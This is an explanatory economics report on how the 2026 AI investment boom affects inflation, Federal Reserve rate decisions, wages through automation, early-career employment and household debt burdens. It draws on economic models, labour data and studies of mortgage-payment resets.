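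Inflation then accelerated in October, and many officials signalled support for another rate increase, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). The committee next meets on 8 and 9 December, and investors expect it to raise rates by a quarter of a point, to between 4.00 and 4.25 per cent.

Higher interest rates may not be the right response to a chip shortage. If memory prices jump once and then stay level, they add to inflation for twelve months and then stop. A rate increase takes about as long to have its full effect, so raising rates now could slow the economy just as the problem was going away. Central banks often "look through" such shocks, meaning they leave rates alone. They are more likely to raise rates if they expect prices to keep climbing for years, or if businesses and workers come to expect high inflation and set prices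 and wages accordingly.

Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, reports that Cook thinks part of the surge in chip, computer and software prices should ease as supply catches up, and that raising rates to fight it could be a mistake. Cook worries more about data centres drawing on the construction workers and energy that the rest of the economy uses. McKay, the Minneapolis Fed economist, doubts that the shock will be brief, because investment in data centres could continue for years, whereas a tariff raises prices once.

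Daly grew more concerned about AI's effect on prices over five months. In June, Daly did not think AI was behind the rise in inflation and called its long-run effect on prices "not a pressing issue" for interest rates. In October, Daly warned that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up, and so last longer than the Federal Reserve would normally be willing to ignore, according to Brown and Irwin's *SF Fed president* (2026). The German news report *Fed-Mitglied Daly warnt, dass KI die Inflation anheizt, und erwartet weitere Zinserhöhungen* (2026) said that by November Daly had no doubt that AI had added to price pressure and expected further rate increases.

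In February, Barr already thought that the boom could raise inflation in the near term and would not justify lower rates, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed's Barr signals patience on rates, warns AI boom could be inflationary* (2026). In September, Barr listed the boom alongside tariffs and conflict in the Middle East as a shock to the economy, RISMedia reported. Barr worried that price rises were more likely to spread after such a long period of high inflation.

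### The promise of lower inflation later

Before becoming chairman, Warsh argued the opposite, that AI could be a powerful force for lower inflation, as Schmedders (2026) recalls in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. The argument depends on the labour cost of each unit of output, which grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth. If hourly wages rise by 4 per cent and output per hour by 1.5 per cent, labour costs per unit rise by 2.5 per cent. If AI raises productivity growth to 3 per cent, the same wage rise increases them by only 1 per cent. Companies can then keep their prices down without losing profit, and the central bank can allow faster growth at a lower interest rate.

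Few of Warsh's colleagues dispute that this could happen eventually. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, said in November that the boom was raising demand and inflation now and that productivity gains could push prices down only "in the future", but he gave no date (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Cook expects modest relief within the next few years, but too late to offset the price pressure of late 2026.

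The productivity figures support their caution. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?*, look at total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy turns labour and capital into output. This measure has grown by an average of 1.11 per cent a year since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, slightly below the historical average of 1.23 per cent, and by only 0.32 per cent over the four quarters to the end of 2025. Output per worker has done better, and the Federal Reserve called productivity growth strong in September. Carollo and colleagues find that this improvement mostly began before generative AI could have caused it.

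Some evidence supports Warsh's view. Horwich cites European research that found lower inflation in sectors where more firms had adopted AI. But lower costs in one sector may do little to ease shortages in another. McKay points out that the tasks AI helps with first don't make it easier to build a data centre, so faster programming won't increase the supply of electricians or transformers.

The 1990s are the precedent for relying on productivity growth when setting interest rates. Alan Greenspan, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, resisted calls to raise rates because he believed that computers were expanding what the economy could produce. He was right, as Liberty Street Economics notes, but the dot-com crash followed anyway. Warsh now sounds less certain. In August, he asked whether AI would raise productivity across the economy, and if so when. In November, he spoke at length about the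 risks of job losses and a fall in share prices but did not mention inflation. A task force he appointed to study AI's implications for policy is due to make recommendations by the end of the year.

### Is money tight?

Money is tight when the real policy rate is above the neutral rate. After the September increase, the middle of the policy range was 3.875 per cent. Subtracting inflation of 3.7 per cent leaves a real rate of about 0.2 per cent. Roytburg reports that seven officials put the long-run policy rate at about 3 per cent, which implies a neutral real rate of about 1 per cent once inflation returns to 2 per cent. The real policy rate is about 0.8 points below that, so money is loose by this test.

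The result depends on which inflation figure one subtracts:

| Inflation measure | Inflation | Real policy rate | Compared with a neutral rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' projection for 2026 | 3.7% | 0.2% | Loose by 0.8 points |
| Core PCE, year to July 2026 | 3.3% | 0.6% | Loose by 0.4 points |
| Officials' projection for 2027 | 2.3% | 1.6% | Tight by 0.6 points |
| Core CPI, three months, at a yearly rate | 1.6% | 2.3% | Tight by 1.3 points |

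The Trump administration cites the last of these measures, which Roytburg reported in September. It covers only three months, so one unusually low reading can lower it sharply. In principle the 2027 projection is the best guide, because someone who borrows today repays in future dollars. But it is a forecast by officials, and inflation has stayed above their target for more than five years. Money is tight if inflation over the coming year will be below about 2.9 per cent, and loose if it will be higher.

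Rising inflation can also loosen policy without any decision by the central bank. In February, when the policy rate was between 3.50 and 3.75 per cent, Tom Barkin, the president of the Richmond Fed, said it was at the higher end of neutral, according to investingLive (2026). Inflation was then 3 per cent, so the real rate was about 0.6 per cent. When inflation reached 3.7 per cent, the same policy rate left the real rate slightly below zero, and the September increase raised it only to 0.2 per cent. Warsh seems to have taken a similar view, saying that the increase had "removed a dose of accommodation", meaning that it made loose policy less loose.

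The neutral rate is uncertain too. If the AI boom has raised it from 1 to 1.5 per cent, monetary policy is close to neutral even on the 2027 projection. Liberty Street Economics explains that this is hard to settle while a new technology is spreading, because output rises both when an economy is overheating and when its capacity is growing, and the figures can look the same for years.

Households don't borrow at the policy rate, and the long-term bond yields behind mortgage rates have moved a good deal. Axios (2026) reported that the ten-year government yield fell below 4 per cent in late February. Long-term yields then rose in the spring and again between late August and mid-September. They can also rise because the central bank does too little. Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive interviewed by Once (2026) in *Fed rate hike all but certain*, predicts that mortgage rates would rise if the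 Federal Reserve skipped its December increase, because bond investors would lose confidence that it would control inflation.

Lenders also add a margin for their costs and the risk of default. If inflation is 3.7 per cent, a family with a 6.5 per cent mortgage pays a real rate of 2.8 per cent, even when the real policy rate is 0.2 per cent. Interest rates also don't show the effect on families who are refused a loan. Banks can tighten lending standards, such as the minimum credit score or deposit, without changing their advertised rates.

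So money can be loose for the economy as a whole but tight for many households. In September, officials lowered their forecast of year-end unemployment from 4.3 to 4.1 per cent, and the committee described business investment as robust. Neither suggests that high rates were severely slowing the economy. Housing, which is more sensitive to interest rates, was still weak, while technology companies kept borrowing.

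It is hard for central banks to slow the boom without hurting other borrowers first. A company that expects a data centre to earn 20 per cent a year is unlikely to cancel it because its borrowing costs rise from 6 to 6.25 per cent. The same quarter-point rise may put a house out of reach for a family already at the limit of what a bank will lend them.

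## How automation can lower wages while returns to capital rise

A company that expects a data centre to earn 20 per cent a year usually hopes its customers will buy computing to replace work they now pay people to do. Some of those people will lose income. But cheaper production also leaves someone with more money, and their spending creates work for others. Average wages fall if the owners of capital gain more than the whole increase in productivity, and economists disagree about how likely that is.

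### The task model

Economists commonly analyse automation with the task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) developed in *The Race between Man and Machine*. It divides production into tasks instead of jobs. A claims processor at an insurance company, for example, reads forms, checks them against the policy, phones customers and judges whether their stories are plausible. Machines can do some of these tasks, and can do more as they improve. The insurer uses a machine for any task that it can do for less than a person would cost.

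Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. When an insurer automates some of its work, the displacement effect lowers wages because the insurer needs fewer hours of labor. The productivity effect raises wages because insurance gets cheaper, and customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else, both of which increase demand for people who do the tasks that machines can't.

Software that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces is worse for wages than software that is far cheaper. Suppose an insurer pays its staff $5 million a year to settle claims, and software takes over half the work, so the staff lose $2.5 million in pay. If the software costs $2 million, customers save at most $500,000, and spending that money elsewhere can't create enough work to make up for the loss. If the software costs only $200,000, customers could save $2.3 million, and their spending could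 replace much more of the lost pay.

New kinds of work can also offset displacement. The insurer may need people to audit the software's decisions or handle appeals against them. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where capital is fixed, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages, while new tasks for people have the opposite effects.

Some workers have more to lose from automation because their job pays more than they could earn anywhere else. Economists call the difference a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that employers automate these jobs first. Suppose the claims processor earns $28 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine does the same work for $24. The insurer saves $4 an hour and the processor loses $8. The economy is $4 worse off, because it now spends $24 on a machine to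 free up labour worth $20. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such losses were sizable and offset part of the productivity gains from automation.

### Who gets the productivity gain

An accounting relation, which Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) derive in *Uneven Growth*, shows when average wages can fall. In a competitive economy, everything produced goes either to workers as wages or to the owners of capital as payment for its use:

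Output = (wage × hours worked) + (rental rate × amount of capital)

The rental rate is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, roughly the real return its owners require plus depreciation. If technology raises output by 2 per cent with the same hours and the same capital, payments to workers and owners must together rise by 2 per cent of output. In growth rates, the relation reads:

Productivity growth = (labour share × wage growth) + (capital share × growth in the rental rate)

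With a labour share of 0.6, a capital share of 0.4 and a 2 per cent gain in productivity, the result depends on the rental rate:

| Change in the rental rate | Calculation | Change in the average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% ÷ 0.6 | +3.3% |
| +5% | (2% − 0.4 × 5%) ÷ 0.6 | 0% |
| +10% | (2% − 0.4 × 10%) ÷ 0.6 | −3.3% |

A fairly small rise in the required return can produce the result in the last row. If capital loses 10 per cent of its value a year and investors want a real return of 5 per cent, the rental rate is 15 per cent. If they come to want 6.5 per cent, the rental rate rises by a tenth, to 16.5 per cent. Wages are unchanged when the required return reaches 5.75 per cent. With a larger productivity gain of 5 per cent, average wages fall only if the required return goes above about 6.9 per cent.

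So average wages can fall only if capital's rental rate rises enough. The economist Herbert Simon reached this result in a 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019). Simon concluded that technology could lower real wages only if it increased the capital needed for production so much that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply.

The return in this relation is the real return that investors require over the life of a machine. A central bank changes it very little by raising its policy rate for a year or two. This return and interest rates can even move in opposite directions for decades. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on wealthy Americans' investments rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, while yields on government bonds fell. Automation could therefore lower wages while mortgage rates fall. For borrowers to face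 lower pay and higher interest rates together, the higher return on capital has to raise the rates on household loans, as it may when AI firms and homebuyers compete for the same savings.

The average wage can also rise while many workers' pay falls. Suppose all workers start with the same pay, then four-fifths get a 6 per cent raise and the rest take a 7.5 per cent cut. The average wage rises by 3.3 per cent, but lenders to the last fifth have reason to worry about being repaid.

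The relation also leaves out any third group with a claim on output. If a few AI firms face little competition, they can charge more than their capital costs them. Suppose their licence fees take an extra 3 per cent of output while productivity rises by 2 per cent and the rental rate doesn't change. Workers then lose 1 per cent of output, and wages fall by 1.7 per cent. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) assumes that such fees take about an eighth of all output, and considers a case in which they double.

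### How readily savers supply capital

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) has the most reassuring result: new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, according to Digitopoly's summary. The paper gives a general proof under stated assumptions and doesn't forecast how much wages would rise. The crucial assumption is that savers supply as much capital as firms want at an unchanged interest rate, so the required return on capital can't rise and workers as a group get the whole productivity gain.

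A machine's yearly cost depends partly on its purchase price. If a server costs $10,000 and the required return is 16.5 per cent a year, it costs its user $1,650 a year. If its price falls to $9,000, the yearly cost drops to $1,485, slightly less than the $1,500 a year that the $10,000 server cost when the required return was 15 per cent. Caselli and Manning found that the prices of investment goods had fallen relative to consumer prices. In 2026, however, memory chips and computers rose in price faster than consumer goods did, so their condition of falling relative prices did not hold for AI equipment, at least while the shortages lasted.

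Moll commented on the Digitopoly article that he, Rachel and Restrepo had a project that would "break this result". In their model, about 4.5 per cent of households lose all their wealth each year, for example when an owner dies without leaving it to heirs or a business fails. Because other households have to build up new capital to replace it, savers supply more capital only if they earn a higher return.

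One simulation assumed that automation caused the whole fall in the American labour share between 1980 and 2014. Capital's share rose from about 34.5 to 43 per cent, and the return to capital rose from 6.5 to 7.2 per cent. Machines did the automated tasks 30 per cent more cheaply than people, but this raised total productivity by only about 2.5 per cent, which left little extra income to divide between workers and owners of capital. Average wages were 3 per cent lower in 2020 than they would have been without automation, and 1 per cent lower in the long run. In a version where savers supplied unlimited capital at the old return, average wages rose.

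The losses were much larger for some workers. In a more detailed version of the model, wages fell for most of the 80 per cent of people with the lowest pay. They fell by 10 per cent at the 25th percentile of pay and rose by 7 per cent at the 95th. The lower half of households lost between 5 and 10 per cent of their total income, while the richest 0.1 per cent gained 55 per cent.

This simulation probably overstates how much automation reduced the labour share, because rising profit margins may also have reduced it, as Moll and colleagues acknowledge. But they assume that when the return rises by one percentage point, savers eventually increase the supply of capital by about half. They note that much of the evidence points to a weaker response, in which case wages would do worse than in the simulation.

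*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) shows that automation's effect on wages can depend on the supply of capital. It models the European Union, with machines taking over another 5 per cent of tasks in private business and 2.5 per cent in public services. Each newly automated task costs 20 per cent less. If capital is available at a fixed rental rate, output grows by 12 per cent and wages rise. If the amount of capital can't change, the same technology makes wages fall.

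The actual economy is closer to the case where capital is fixed at first, because companies need years to build power lines, chip factories and data centres. Wages may therefore fall early in an AI boom and recover once there is more capital.

### When capital and workers both gain

Workers can gain even when the return on capital is high. In Yango's *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), better AI raises the return on all kinds of capital and, with the most plausible settings, wages as well. The AI replaces people in some tasks but makes them more productive overall. For instance, software that drafts every claim decision may allow each processor to handle twice as many claims. In the model, wages fall only if firms can substitute AI for labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI that can take over whole jobs.

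Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, examines what determines whether automation raises or lowers consumption and the capital stock. In the bad case, automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move into better jobs, and most of the new profits go to a small group of owners. It also makes existing machines obsolete, raising depreciation from 6 per cent a year to more than 18 per cent. Faster depreciation raises the rental rate on capital without making anyone richer, because the extra income only pays for replacing worn-out or outdated equipment. Consumption and capital both end up lower than they would without automation. In the good case, with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and wider ownership, both end up higher.

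Bayraktar compares the scenarios with American data and finds the United States near the boundary between the two. This is a weak basis for a forecast because Bayraktar chose the figures for obsolescence and retraining to build the scenarios, not to match measured effects. But the assumption about low-skilled workers matters a great deal. If AI helps them move up instead of holding them back, consumption and output rise substantially even with the same amount of automation.

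### A race between automation and investment

Much larger changes in wages are possible if AI can do nearly everything. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) studies the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task a human can. It ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do harder tasks. Production needs every kind of task, so tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks, and the people who do them can earn more.

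| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, along with output growth of about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

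Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people. If technology advances faster than companies can build machines, there are too few machines to do all the work that could be automated. Many displaced people then compete with machines for that work and can earn only what it would cost to produce the same output with a machine. Wages recover in the last scenario because companies build enough machines to do all of this work, so people work only on tasks that need a human and their labour becomes scarce again.

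With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of almost two-thirds, while the yearly return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6 to 40 per cent. A household that lives on wages and had spent 30 per cent of its income on debt payments would then need more than 80 per cent to make the same payments.

Wages grow fastest when automation proceeds at a moderate speed. In the version of the model with an endless supply of harder tasks, wages eventually grow by 10 per cent a year if machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18 per cent when machines take over 9 per cent of those tasks a year. When they take over 15 per cent, investment can't keep up and wage growth drops to 6 per cent. When they take over more than 18 per cent, wages collapse. These growth rates depend on the assumption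 that capital is extraordinarily productive, so they are no guide to an actual economy. The more useful finding is the general pattern that automation raises wages as long as investment keeps pace with it.

Scarce natural resources make it harder for investment to keep pace with automation. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years, wages have fallen to the level of machine costs. The supply of copper and electricity is only partly fixed, because mines and power stations can expand, though slowly.

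### Who has lost work so far

The strongest evidence that AI has already reduced employment for some workers concerns those in their early twenties. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports the main figures from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's August 2026 update of their study of American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 19 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The gap had been 15 per cent in data up to July 2025.

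The 19 per cent is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs lost. Employment in this age group fell by 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the rest. If employment starts at 100 in both, it ends at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110. About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable losses.

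Household survey data up to September 2026 also show young workers in exposed jobs falling behind, but they show smaller job losses. According to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the number of young people in exposed jobs fell by roughly an eighth relative to other occupations and older workers, but hardly changed in absolute terms.

AI may not be the only cause of the decline. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on remote work, which makes it harder to train junior staff and became common slightly before generative AI did. The Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. But the payroll study finds the decline only in occupations where people use AI to automate work. In occupations where they mainly use it to assist workers, employment has held steady or grown. Neither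 remote work nor interest rates would obviously produce that difference, so AI probably explains at least part of the decline.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and total employment, but it also describes losses in narrow groups. On one online labour platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, while demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent after the release.

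These findings are compatible because losses in a small group hardly affect a national total. Suppose AI eliminated 10,000 American jobs a month. Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that monthly changes in total employment ranged from a loss of 156,000 to a gain of 214,000 in 2026. Nobody could therefore see AI's contribution in the headline figure, even though the 10,000 people who lost their jobs would still have loan payments to make.

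Average pay can hide losses too. An office with eight experienced workers on $40 an hour and two juniors on $20 pays an average of $36. If it replaces both juniors with software, its average wage rises to $40, although nobody has had a pay rise.

### Pay and jobs in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *Shockingly Weak Jobs Report Shows Growth Stalled in November*. But unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent because 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Average hourly pay rose 3.0 per cent over the year, but prices rose 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell by about 0.7 per cent.

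Economists read the report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that employers had stopped adding jobs because few people were left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and pointed out that pay was growing more slowly than at any time in more than five years. Long's reading fits the wage figures better, because employers who wanted to hire but couldn't find people would probably offer higher pay.

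Much of the fall in real wages during the AI boom came from higher prices, which tariffs and the war in Iran had pushed up, although the fall resembles what the pessimistic models predict. Without AI's most visible contribution to inflation, real pay would still have fallen by more than half a per cent. If inflation had been at the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, the same rise in nominal pay would have left workers about 1 per cent better off.

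Slow pay growth also has explanations besides automation. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, and workers with few other offers have little leverage to ask for higher pay. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000, so the losses were not mainly in the office work that AI does best. Manufacturing, which Rosenberg says benefited from AI investment, gained 13,000 jobs.

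AI could still be holding down pay, for instance if employers refuse raises to workers whose jobs they might automate. Average national pay can't show whether this is happening. A better test would compare similar workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and follow the pay of those who lose their jobs as well as those who keep them.

The cause of a fall in real pay also matters to people with fixed-rate debts, because a wage cut makes their loans harder to repay, while an equal fall caused by inflation may not. Suppose the couple's monthly income had grown by 3 per cent, from $7,000 to $7,210, and the price of their necessities by 3.7 per cent, from $4,000 to $4,148. With debt payments still at $2,100, they would have $962 left, up from $900, and their debt service ratio would fall from 30 to 29 per cent. If prices had instead stayed the same and automation had cut their pay by 0.7 per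 cent, their real pay would have fallen by about as much, but they would have $851 left and their ratio would rise slightly.

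## How higher rates reach household budgets

A pay cut shows up in the next payslip, but higher interest rates reach a household one loan at a time. Some payments rise within weeks and others stay the same for 30 years, so two families with equal debts can pay very different amounts after the same rise in rates.

### When each loan gets more expensive

Rates on credit cards and home-equity lines change fastest. A home-equity line lets owners borrow against their house as needed, up to a limit. American banks usually set both rates as a margin over the prime rate, a benchmark that by convention is three percentage points above the top of the Federal Reserve's target range. The September 2026 increase raised the prime rate from 6.75 to 7 per cent, and borrowers typically start paying more within one or two billing cycles. People who clear their card every month pay no interest on it.

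Payments on a home-equity line can also rise when rates haven't moved. The borrower may pay only interest for the first years, often ten, but then has to repay the principal as well. On $60,000 at 9 per cent, the monthly payment then rises from $450 to $540 if repayment takes 20 years.

Most car loans have fixed rates, so higher rates affect a family only when it buys its next car. The monthly payment on a five-year, $30,000 loan is $28 higher at 8 per cent than at 6 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in the price of the car would add about twice as much. Federal student loans also keep the rate that applied when the student borrowed.

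American homeowners with a 30-year fixed mortgage keep their rate until they move, and can refinance if rates fall. Higher rates affect people who buy a first home or move. Some workers displaced by automation will have to move to find a job, and they usually can't take their mortgage with them. Replacing a $400,000 loan at 4 per cent with one of the same size at 6 per cent adds nearly $490 to the monthly payment.

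### Where mortgages reset

Fixed-rate loans made up 85 per cent of American mortgages at the end of 2013, according to *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default* (Fuster and Willen, 2012, later updated). Denmark was the only other country with a comparable share of long-term fixed loans.

British borrowers usually fix their rate for two, three or five years and then take out a new deal. About 7 million of Britain's 9 million owner-occupier mortgages will move to a new deal between June 2026 and December 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Projects Higher Payments for 6.5 Million Owner-Occupier Mortgages* (2026). Canadian mortgages commonly come up for renewal every five years. Most Australian mortgages have variable rates, and many Swedish borrowers choose a rate that changes every three months.

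An American data-centre boom could raise mortgage payments in Britain before it affects most American homeowners. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. But British bond yields have risen mainly because energy prices and resilient growth have led investors to expect higher policy rates.

Some variable-rate loans give borrowers a way to absorb higher payments. Many Australian mortgages, for example, have a redraw facility, which lets borrowers who have paid ahead of schedule take the extra money back out. Someone who is $10,000 ahead could cover a $500 increase in the monthly payment for 20 months. This may be why an Australian study found that changes in mortgage payments had little effect on spending. *How Do Interest Rates Affect Consumption?* (Foulis, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) cites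 that study as an exception.

### One household's budget

Suppose a household takes home $8,000 a month. It has just taken out a $400,000 mortgage at 4 per cent over 30 years. It also has a $60,000 interest-only home-equity line at 7 per cent and owes $10,000 on credit cards at 21 per cent. Then floating rates rise by two points, essentials cost 10 per cent more and pay falls by 20 per cent. The last column shows what happens if the mortgage also resets to 6 per cent, as it might in Britain or Canada.

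| Monthly amount | Before | After, with a fixed mortgage | After, with a mortgage reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $8,000 | $6,400 | $6,400 |
| Mortgage | $1,910 | $1,910 | $2,398 |
| Home-equity line | $350 | $450 | $450 |
| Credit card interest | $175 | $192 | $192 |
| Car loan | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| Essentials | $3,000 | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| **Left over** | **$1,965** | **−$52** | **−$540** |

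With a fixed mortgage, the pay cut accounts for $1,600 of the $2,017 change, essentials for $300 and floating-rate debt for $117. The $117 turns what would be a $65 monthly surplus into a $52 shortfall. But a two-point rise takes eight quarter-point increases, and the Federal Reserve has made only one since 2023.

Savings of $5,000 would cover a monthly shortfall of $52 for eight years, and the household could probably close the gap by shopping more carefully. In practice, card companies usually also require a payment of about 1 per cent of the balance on top of the interest. This adds $100 a month to the shortfall, which would use up the savings in less than three years.

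The mortgage reset shortens the time the household's savings last to just over nine months, and higher interest payments now account for about a quarter of the total change. But without the pay cut, the household could absorb the reset and all the other changes and still have more than $1,000 to spare.

A fixed rate helps less when someone loses a whole job. If two partners earn the same and one stops earning, the monthly shortfall is about $2,450 with the fixed mortgage and $2,940 with the reset one. Not counting any unemployment benefit, the savings run out in about two months either way.

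### What happened when payments fell

Tracking defaults on adjustable-rate loans as their rates rise can badly mislead researchers about the effect of higher payments, because safer borrowers may refinance first. Suppose 1,000 borrowers face an increase. In a normal year, 1 per cent of the 800 safer borrowers and 6 per cent of the 200 riskier ones default, or 20 people in all. Before the increase, 600 of the safer borrowers refinance with another lender. If the remaining 200 safer and 200 riskier borrowers default at their usual rates, 14 of them default. The default rate rises from 2 to 3.5 per cent, even though the higher payments caused none of the defaults. Researchers who counted defaults instead would see a drop from 20 to 14 and might conclude that higher payments do no harm.

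Fuster and Willen avoided this problem by studying payments that went down. They followed 221,000 American Alt-A mortgages from 2005 and the first half of 2006. Lenders made these loans to people with minor credit problems or incomplete proof of income. The rate stayed fixed for three, five, seven or ten years and then moved with the market, and borrowers paid only interest for the first ten years. By the time the five-year loans reset, in 2010 and 2011, market rates had fallen sharply. The average rate on these loans fell by about three percentage points, which cut the payment roughly in half. Borrowers got this reduction automatically, and most owed so much more than their home was worth that they couldn't have refinanced.

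The monthly rate at which borrowers with five-year loans fell 60 days behind dropped from 1.7 per cent three months before the reset to 0.5 per cent three months after it. There was no similar drop among borrowers whose loans had a longer fixed period and had not yet reset. After adjusting for other differences, Fuster and Willen estimate that halving the payment reduces the risk of falling behind by about 55 per cent. The effect was just as large among people who owed more than 140 per cent of their home's value. Borrowers who were already behind became roughly twice as likely to catch up.

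These results complicate the case for fixed-rate mortgages. If AI causes incomes, house prices and interest rates to fall together, fixed-rate borrowers with negative equity can't refinance to lower their payments, whereas adjustable-rate borrowers' payments would fall automatically. Fuster and Willen conclude that fixed rates reduce the risk of default only when house prices fall while interest rates rise. That combination had not occurred nationally in the United States since at least the 1970s, although it had occurred in some regions.

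In *Interest Rate Pass-Through*, Di Maggio, Kermani and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of reset to study spending. They matched the mortgages of 46,578 borrowers, most with good credit, to their credit reports, and compared people whose rate had reset with people who had the same type of loan but whose rate had not yet reset. After the reset, payments fell by about $940 a month, or 53 per cent. Borrowers spent about $108 a month more on cars bought with loans, an increase of 35 per cent, and used roughly a tenth of the extra money to pay off debt faster. Those with little housing wealth increased their car spending almost twice as much as others. Credit reports don't record cash purchases or bank savings, so much of the remaining money is hard to trace.

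Di Maggio and colleagues also studied 71,741 borrowers with more ordinary mortgages, the kind that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. Cutting their payments by about 20 per cent reduced default over two years by about 40 per cent. The benefits seem to have reached other people too, since areas with more adjustable-rate mortgages had fewer defaults on other consumer debts, smaller falls in house prices and better job growth in local services.

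### Whether the results work in reverse

A household whose payment falls by $940 can save most of the money, but if its payment rises by $940, it has to find the full amount. Payment increases might therefore hurt households more than equal decreases help them.

Scharlemann and Shore (2017) measured the effect of payment increases directly in *The Effect of Changing Mortgage Payments on Default and Prepayment*. They studied the Home Affordable Modification Program, which the American government set up in 2009 to lower struggling homeowners' payments. Some borrowers paid as little as 2 per cent interest for five years. Their rate then rose by up to one percentage point a year until it reached what the market rate had been when they joined. Few borrowers refinanced to avoid the increase, because they still paid less than the market rate.

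A one-point increase in a borrower's interest rate raised the risk of default by about 20 per cent compared with similar borrowers whose rate didn't change. For example, a risk of 0.6 per cent a month would rise to 0.72 per cent, or 12 more defaults each month among 10,000 borrowers. In the published version of their paper, Scharlemann and Shore also report that missed payments jump when the rate rises, and that the effect then weakens but doesn't disappear.

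This is close to what Fuster and Willen's result would imply in reverse. Raising the interest rate from 2 to 3 per cent increases the payment on a loan with 30 years left by about 14 per cent. If default responds to increases as strongly as it did to cuts, a rise of that size should make default about 16 per cent more likely. A sudden increase could cause more defaults, because the borrowers in the government programme had known about theirs for five years and those least able to cope had probably dropped out already.

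European evidence points to a stronger response. *How Does Monetary Policy Pass-Through Affect Mortgage Default?* (2021) compares two types of adjustable-rate mortgage that Irish banks offered in the 2000s. A 1 per cent higher payment was associated with a 5.8 per cent higher likelihood of default, and the effect was larger for borrowers in negative equity. Bandoni, Jarmulska and Fourné (2025), in *Mortgage loan rates and the defaults of variable rate mortgages*, find that rate increases between 2014 and 2019 affected default in the euro area more than rate cuts did. The risk was concentrated among people who had borrowed when rates were extremely low, perhaps because they had been able to take on larger loans.

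For the household in the example, a reset from 4 to 6 per cent raises the mortgage payment by about 26 per cent. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 such households would otherwise default in a year. That number would rise to about 13 if Fuster and Willen's estimate is applied in reverse, or to about 25 using the Irish estimate. Both estimates come from unusual groups of borrowers, and the Irish one may not hold for such a large increase. Even if 25 in every 1,000 defaulted, most households would keep paying their mortgages, though many would have to cut back on other things.

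The effect on spending also depends on house prices. Foulis and colleagues studied 6.8 million British mortgage deals that expired between 2015 and 2024, with spending records for about 70,000. They compared borrowers whose deals ended at the same time but had begun when rates were different. A one-percentage-point fall in rates raised borrowers' spending by about 3 per cent over the next six months. Lower payments accounted for only about a third of borrowers' extra cash. The rest came from new borrowing, mostly because lower rates had pushed up house prices and given owners more to borrow against.

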